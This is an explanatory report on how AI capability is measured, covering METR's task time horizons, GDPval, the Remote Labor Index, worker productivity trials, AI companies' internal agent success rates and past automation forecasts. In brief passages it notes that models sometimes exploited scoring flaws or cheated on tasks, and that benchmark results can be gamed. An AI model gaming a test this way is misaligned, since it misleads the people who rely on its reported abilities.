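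Predicting one test from another mostly requires getting the order of the models right, and that order holds despite this objection. The index and a plain ranking of the models have a correlation of about 0.97. The 4.3-month doubling time is more vulnerable, because it will hold in future only if a point on the index keeps corresponding to the same gain in task length as new models and tests arrive.

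## How long a task can AI complete, and how is that measured?

METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and publishes time horizons for new models. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is, but people often mistake them for how long the AI works. A model that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

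### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes a method based on 170 tasks, all of which a computer can mark. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

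To time the tasks, METR gave most of them to skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no usable timings.

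METR then runs each model as an agent on the same tasks, about eight times per task in the original study and six times now. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, and on tasks that give a score, the model succeeds if it reaches a threshold based on human performance. Reviewers also look for attempts in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

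*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, and *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *p* is 80% when *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*) equals ln 4, so if *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller *β* puts the two horizons further apart.

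METR's formula has the same mathematical form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates a test's difficulty from models' scores, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it.

### From one hour to 27 hours

GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. In March 2025, the best model METR had measured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between those dates, with a margin of error of about a month. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

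By the end of 2025 the best models were passing most of the tasks. In January 2026 METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks. METR had added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat. The table shows how the 50% horizons changed, in minutes.

| Model | Original suite | Revised suite | Confidence interval, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
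| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

On the revised suite, older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, so progress looked faster. Among models released since 2023, the doubling time went from 165 days on the original suite to 131 on the revised one. The starting date matters even more. On the revised suite, the doubling time is 196 days if the trend starts in 2019 (using the original estimates for the oldest models) and 89 days if it starts in 2024. At those rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.6 or 17 in a year, respectively.

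The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. This made it hard to measure the next models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The upper bound is so high because the model passed most of the tasks, and to estimate where success drops to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

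A harder set of tasks followed on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising tenfold in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

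The increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is about 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. That is slightly slower than the reported rate but much faster than the original rate of one every seven months. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between.

### Why a 12-hour model fails some one-hour tasks

If an AI has the same chance of making an unrecoverable mistake in every hour of work, its 80% horizon should be about 32% of its 50% horizon, whatever the failure rate is. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is exp(−*λt*), where *λ* is the failure rate. It succeeds half the time when *λt* = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and 80% of the time when *λt* = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223, so the ratio of the two horizons is 0.223/0.693 ≈ 0.32.

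For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the simple model predicts an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 50 minutes, but METR measured about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap is similar for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, so the simple model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the measured figure as 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

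Putting 12 hours and 70 minutes into METR's formula gives a slope *β* of about 0.6. The table compares the resulting curve with a constant failure rate.

| Length of task for a person | Success on METR's fitted curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |

The model fails more short tasks than the constant rate predicts, and it completes more long ones. One likely reason is that success depends heavily on the kind of task as well as its length. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest.

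This affects how much retrying helps. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. If the tasks divide into thirds as GPT-5's did, and the variable third has a 50% chance per attempt, three attempts produce a success on only 62.5% of tasks. But a firm that learns which kinds of task the model reliably completes can delegate those, including some that take people many hours.

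Recovery from mistakes may explain the better results on long tasks, because an agent that notices and fixes its errors does not add the same risk of failure with every extra hour. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed attempts and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31. The reasoning model o1 did so in 2 of 32, though it gave up too early in half of its failed attempts.

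Some of the gap probably comes from the measurement. If the human timings are wrong, METR may class a hard task as short or an easy task as long, which flattens the fitted curve. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A model that passes about 80% of tasks in that range could have an 80% horizon almost anywhere within it. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is inside the range, so it is weak evidence of how reliable that model was compared with its predecessors.

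The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may have narrowed since. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, according to Naam, and its 50% horizon was about 16 hours. That one-to-four ratio is close to what a constant failure rate would produce, but 16 hours was also the longest horizon the suite could measure.

### Objections and METR's replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he writes that the graph "pertains only to software-development tasks" and does not address reliable performance. METR replies that the 80% horizon shows a very similar trend and that it cannot yet measure a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, nearly all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could not score 99%.

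Delegating a task to AI can be worthwhile for a firm even at a success rate well below 50%, if the firm can check the results quickly. The skilled people also failed often, succeeding in 286 of their 558 attempts (51%) at tasks longer than a minute.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unrealistic for us to learn much from them about real work. A computer must be able to score them, which leaves little room for open-ended work or sensible judgement. The agent doesn't need to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and its mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Witkin took these points from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones.

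Kwa and colleagues tried to find out how much messiness matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 factors, such as whether a task was novel or its environment kept changing. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at about the same pace on both. The result is stronger evidence for the trend in time horizons than for any single estimate. It covers only tasks that a computer can mark, so it doesn't show whether progress is as fast on other tasks.

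Other critics object that the result depends on very few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, about 14 tasks that take a few hours mattered most for the leading models of 2025, and many of them were security contests in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. Descriptions of the tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. With 14 tasks, passing three more raises the success rate from 50% to 71%. METR's later suites have more long tasks, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

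The human timings are a larger source of doubt about the horizons themselves. Witkin calls METR's sample of people small and biased. In a small METR test on the organisation's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' results matched what the contractors' times predicted and fell short of what the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratios held for the new tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work for someone who knows the project well.

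METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its average completion times, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes the failures, which raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as they differed from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot rule out. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the newest models' horizons would be too low.

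In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its time-horizon analysis. The mistake was in the regularisation, a part of the fit that discourages extreme values. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

Using a logarithmic scale also makes it easy to find exponential growth. Suppose a suite has ten tasks that take one minute, ten that take two minutes, ten that take four, and so on, and every six months a model masters the next length. The score on the suite then grows linearly, by ten tasks each time, while the time horizon grows exponentially, doubling each time.

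METR replies that an exponential curve fits its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. This shows that the doublings have come at a fairly regular rate, but not that each doubling is an equally large step for AI. Fithian tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting the data determine how a task's difficulty relates to the time it takes humans. The assumption held fairly well except between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

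Between 2023 and early 2025, the best models moved through a range of task lengths where longer tasks are not much harder, so some of the rapid growth in those years reflects the choice of scale. The later growth from one hour to 27 hours was on tasks that get harder as they get longer.

### Tests of judgement

METR's method requires a clear success or failure for each of about 1,000 attempts per model. It can't produce a time horizon for work such as choosing a research question, where people may disagree about the result or learn only years later whether the choice was good. METR therefore tested judgement separately for its November update.

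Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to use.

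It is hard to say how fast models are improving at such work, since a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" does not give a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### What a time horizon implies about a job

A model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day of someone's job. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who start with little more than the written instructions. An experienced employee knows the code, the customers and what the team tried last year. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even in software, the agents METR tested did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when an automated test scored it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents used in the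 company's own research completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them in October 2026.

A long horizon isn't always necessary either. METR counts a task as long only if it doesn't split easily into independent parts, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Many jobs consist mostly of short tasks. An employee who answers customers' emails all year never does a task that takes even a day. To replace that employee, a model needs only a short horizon, but at a high success rate, so the 80% horizon is more informative than the 50% one, and a 99% horizon would be better still.

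Suppose a worker does eight separate one-hour tasks a day, and a firm gives them all to a model with a 12-hour horizon. On the curve fitted above, the model completes 81% of one-hour tasks. It would fail about three tasks every two days and, if the failures were independent, would complete all eight tasks on about 19% of days. The firm would still need someone to find the failures and redo those tasks.

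## Do systems that pass the tests also do the work?

METR's tasks come with full written instructions and automatic scoring, and most paid work has neither. To find out how much this matters, researchers have built tests from paid work and run trials comparing people working with and without AI. AI companies have also begun to publish how often agents succeed at tasks their own staff give them.

### Two tests built from paid work

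GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A task takes a person about seven hours on average and comes with the files needed. The AI system gets one attempt. A professional from the same occupation then compares the system's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or rates them equal.

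In *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), the best system at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and 83% for GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Ties count in the AI's favour, so a system exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%. If graders called one pair in ten a tie, for example, it would score 55%.

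The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and video. The average project took the freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630, though half took less than 12 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then decide by majority whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

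*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that the best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra could do nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest part but only about a fifth of the freelance projects.

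The index's comparison with people is unfair to AI in one respect. It includes only projects that a freelancer had finished, so people automatically score 100%, whereas real clients sometimes get late or poor work.

### Why one test gave 48% and the other 2.5%

In autumn 2025, AI was close to matching experts on GDPval but completed almost none of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Project length could explain much of this gap. Suppose a 29-hour project has four parts, each about the size of a GDPval task, and the client needs all four. If an AI gets each part right 47.6% of the time, independently, it completes 0.476⁴ ≈ 5% of projects. If its success rate on each part rises to 80%, it completes 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%. A moderate improvement on the parts can produce a much larger improvement on whole projects, and the scores between October 2025 and November 2026 roughly fit this pattern. The numbers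 match partly by luck, since the two tests cover different work.

The kind of product probably mattered as much as the length. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Many of the freelance projects end in a video, a three-dimensional model or an architect's drawing, and agents in 2025 were bad at making these and at noticing mistakes in them. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in about 46% of the failures they examined, missing or unfinished parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One agent produced pictures of a house that looked different from picture to picture. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image design, report writing and charts for the web.

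Both tests give the AI more information than a manager usually would. OpenAI cut the GDPval prompts to about 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it had to work out for itself what the job was. Employees often get instructions that short and fill in the rest from memory or by asking a colleague.

### Thousands of ordinary tasks

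GDPval covers 44 occupations, and the freelance projects come from one kind of market. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider sample, starting with 6,648 tasks from O\*NET. The researchers had GPT-4 remove tasks on which AI would save less than 10% of the time. They collected up to two written examples of each remaining task and had five language models, from a pool of 41, respond to each example. People with experience of the work rated more than 60,000 responses from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. Responses rated 1 to 3 need complete or substantial rework, and those rated 4 to 6 are useful after editing. A manager could use responses rated 7 to 9 as they are, with 7 for barely sufficient work, 8 for the quality of an average worker and 9 for something better.

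Across all the models, 60% of responses scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The raters had no human work for comparison, so they judged each response against their own idea of what a worker would produce. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, at 49.8%. Installation, maintenance and repair tasks had the highest, at 69.0%, but that figure covers only the written part of a repairer's job.

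Mertens and colleagues found that models' success rate is only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long. On the curve fitted to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, success falls from 81% on one-hour tasks to 50% on 12-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues compare METR's steep pattern to a crashing wave, because a slightly better model suddenly succeeds at a range of tasks that its predecessor nearly always failed. They call their own pattern a rising tide, in which models improve a little at everything.

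A flat curve also changes the meaning of a doubling time. The fitted relationship is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ *T*,

where *p* is the chance that a manager would accept the response and *T* is the task's length, apparently in minutes. Doubling *T* lowers the right-hand side by 0.27 × 0.301 ≈ 0.08, which is about two percentage points when *p* is near 60%. A model that improves by two points therefore succeeds as often as its predecessor did on tasks half as long. Mertens and colleagues found a doubling every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 3.6, but the success rate itself rose by only 8 to 10 points a year. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models went from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

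The study's design may explain some of the flatness. The raters estimated the length of each task themselves, and errors in those estimates flatten the curve. A task may also take two days at work because someone has to find the information and agree on it with others, and most of that work disappears once the task is a written prompt. The 60% excludes every task that GPT-4 classified as unsuitable, so it is not a share of all work. If the trend continued, models would produce minimally sufficient work on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound because progress may slow.

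### Trials with workers

These tests score the AI's output. Trials with workers measure whether people get more done with the AI, which also depends on how long they spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the output.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants who had it completed 12% more of them, worked 25% faster and did better work. Another task required combining interview notes with a spreadsheet that pointed to the wrong conclusion on its own. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right.

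In METR's first trial, in early 2025, sixteen programmers did 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, and most of them used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025). They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

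The tasks took about two hours on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and had to read the rest before rejecting them. They also knew their projects so well that they needed little help. Less experienced workers gain more. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant, and found that the agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, with little gain among the most skilled.

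A larger METR trial began in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026 in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

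METR believes the real speed-up is probably larger, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. If AI helps most on those tasks, the trial missed much of the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Programmers who run several agents at once also can't easily say how long each task took.

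AI companies often rely on their employees' estimates instead. In October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which had spent weeks reviewing the company's internal data, treated the polls as very weak evidence. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial had been wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

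### What agents do inside AI companies

OpenAI measures its agents on the work its researchers give them. For its September 2026 report, it used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task and whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

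In November, OpenAI updated its method and reported how often agents finish tasks on their own. Its estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary widely by kind of work, as the table shows. The table also includes figures from two accounts of the same report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some of the table's categories are broader than others.

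| Kind of work | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | OpenAI |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | iXBT |
| Communication | 69% | TechRadar |
| Analysis | 58% | TechRadar |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | TechRadar |
| Launching training runs | 35% | OpenAI |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% | iXBT |
| Code for running finished models for users | 25% | OpenAI |

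Karpathy's argument about verifiable tasks does not predict this order well. A computer can test whether code for running models is correct and fast, yet agents do worst on this task. The code has to work with a large private system, and an agent that has never seen the system has to learn it during the task. An agent that watches a training run mostly has to recognise and report problems.

An agent that fails at more than half of its long tasks can still be worth a lot. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at the company's public prices, up from $1,500 in September. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what their teams would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. These answers are hypothetical, and researchers don't pay for their agents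 themselves, so another firm might value the agents less. According to the researchers who built GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, people still supplied most of the main ideas behind those models.

It is unclear how much such help speeds up a company's research overall. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and METR warned that an index of easily checked tasks may overstate the real gain. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, though AI was automating parts of it.

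Benchmarks may also have overstated how well Google's Gemini 4 works in practice. Before its release, unnamed people with access to the model said it did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it, particularly for coding, according to Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*. Google disputed this, and another employee said there was broad agreement inside the company that the model was among the best.

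### Are benchmark horizons 30 to 40 times too long?

Naam uses company records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. At 80% success, the index-based horizon is nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the 16 minutes based on the records, and about six hours for Google, 41 times the nine minutes based on the records. The 16-minute figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

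Those long horizons are projections from the rule of five index points per doubling. The rule is based on earlier models' results on METR's earlier tasks, most of which took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of about four hours is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though this compares an older model with newer ones.

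Insiders' speed could account for much of what remains. If OpenAI's researchers are 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors, as the maintainers were in METR's small test, the ratio of 33 shrinks to between about two and seven. This correction is right only if OpenAI's classifier estimated how long the task would take an OpenAI researcher. If it estimated the time for an ordinary programmer, most of the 33 is real.

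The ratio also depends on using an 80% success rate. A curve of the same shape as METR's, drawn through OpenAI's two October figures, reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours, if each group of tasks is treated as having one length (2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 for the longer). METR's newest estimate for the best public models at 50% is up to 27 hours, about 12 times longer. That is within the range of 5 to 18, so the insiders' speed could explain the entire gap at a 50% success rate. At 80% it probably cannot, because agents fail a surprising number of short tasks at OpenAI.

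Hidden context is the most likely cause of those failures. A researcher who asks an agent to fix an experiment may leave out which version of the data is current, or what a colleague tried last week. Standards can also be hidden. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers of open-source projects review AI repairs that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. In an earlier METR study, AI repairs that passed every test still needed 20 to 30 minutes of human work, about a third of the time the whole job would have taken. Hidden context explains why the scores differ, but a system that replaces an employee still has to cope with it.

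Staff also change what they delegate as models improve. OpenAI found that its researchers gave agents increasingly long and ambitious tasks during 2026. iXBT reports that by mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once at peak times, and over 10% were running at least 16. When another attempt takes little of a researcher's attention, it makes sense to delegate tasks that agents will probably fail, so the success rate understates how much the models have improved.

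The overall success rate can also rise without agents getting better, as OpenAI warns. Agents' work on monitoring and technical help, the two things they do best, grew markedly between January and August. Suppose that agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the rest, and never improve. If monitoring grows from a fifth of their tasks to two-fifths, their overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%. Only a rerun of March's tasks with October's models could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the mix of tasks.

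### Is the gap closing?

Success rates at OpenAI have risen quickly, but Naam says the gap between tests and work is growing. Both can be true because Naam measures the gap by the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The table shows the same kind of curve fitted to OpenAI's figures for March and October.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
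| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. At METR's reported rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a benchmark horizon would have grown 3.8-fold over the same period. The 80% horizon hardly changed. It is the least reliable number in the table, because estimating it means extending the curve well below the two-hour tasks that the data cover, and a change in the mix of tasks could also explain why it hardly changed. Still, the result agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than forecasts implied.

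A 33-fold shortfall is about five doublings. Agents at OpenAI would make it up in a year and a half at METR's benchmark rate, in about two years at the pace of their own 50% horizon, and in nearly eight years at the pace of the 80% horizon. The benchmark horizon would also have grown by then.

The Remote Labor Index allows a cleaner comparison over time, because its projects stay the same and most of them are kept private. The best score rose 16-fold in 13 months. The best agent still fails on nearly six projects in ten, and a client who used it would have to find out which ones.

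## How accurate have forecasts been?

Some forecasts of automation are now old enough to check. In the best-known one, from 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations that computers could probably take over, perhaps within a decade or two. Since then, forecasters have also surveyed AI researchers, run prediction tournaments and extrapolated trends.

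### Experts' ratings of occupations

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to mark 70 occupations as automatable or not, depending on whether the best equipment of the day could do all of an occupation's tasks, given enough data. They then trained a classifier on these 70 occupations to use nine O\*NET ratings to estimate the probability that an occupation would be marked automatable. The ratings covered the abilities they thought were hardest to automate: handling objects in awkward conditions, originality, and social skills such as negotiation. They applied the classifier to 702 occupations and counted any with a probability above 70% as high risk.

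The classifier predicted a hidden half of the experts' marks with an AUROC of about 0.9. This shows that the marks followed a consistent pattern, but the experts could have been consistently wrong.

The 47% estimate also depended on treating each occupation as a single unit, although one accountant may prepare tax returns all day while another mostly advises clients. Epoch AI recounts that when economists in 2016 looked at the tasks of individual workers instead, the high-risk share fell to 9% across the OECD countries.

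Telemarketers topped the list, with a probability of 99%, and their number in the United States fell by more than half over the next ten years. Call blocking and online advertising probably explain part of the decline. But the number of accountants (94%) and heavy truck drivers (79%) grew by about a quarter over the same period. In 2022 Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reviewed the occupations forecasters most often named as at risk and found no general acceleration in job losses.

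Employment is a rough test of Frey and Osborne's work because they forecast what machines could do, not how many people firms would employ. But their ranking also did badly as a forecast of capability. They gave application developers, writers and mathematicians a probability of automation of about 4% or 5%, yet these people do much of the work at which AI has since improved most. The need for originality has protected jobs less than they assumed. The need for dexterity has protected jobs better, since robots still fail at most household tasks.

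### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do 32 specific tasks. The table compares some of the median answers with what happened.

| Task | Median date given in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | AI beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots do it in demonstrations, without clearly matching a worker |
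| Write a simple sorting program in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023 at the latest |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Driverless freight on a few Texas routes since 2025 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals | about 2060 | 2026, though the survey also required AI to choose the theorems |

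The researchers predicted dates that were three years too late for essays and code, about 25 years too late for contest mathematics, and too early for laundry. This comparison is biased, because a forecast for 2050 can so far only have proved too late. Only forecasts for near dates could have been wrong in either direction, and those were off by much less.

The answers also changed with the wording of the question. Respondents who were asked when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median date of 2061. Those asked the same about every occupation gave a median of 2138. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. The respondents may have pictured a familiar task in one case and a whole job, such as a surgeon's, in the other. Grace and colleagues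 repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in 2023, and the two medians were 2047 and 2116. The first was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022, which was conducted before the release of ChatGPT.

Some surveys are too vague to score. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) describes a 2018 survey in which the median respondent expected AI to be able to do 60% of human tasks within ten years, 90% within 25 and 99% within 50. Respondents thought AI could already do about 20%. Individual ten-year forecasts ranged from 10% to 100%. But the survey did not define an automatable task or say how to count tasks, as Epoch AI points out, so even in 2028 nobody will be able to tell which of those forecasts were right.

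### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments avoid this problem by asking questions with a definite answer and a closing date. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks a year ahead. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, they predicted 12.7%, and the best system reached 50.3%. On MMLU, an exam in many school and university subjects, they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They were nearly right about a test of video recognition and slightly too optimistic about recognizing images altered to fool the system, predicting 70.4% when the best result was 66.6%.

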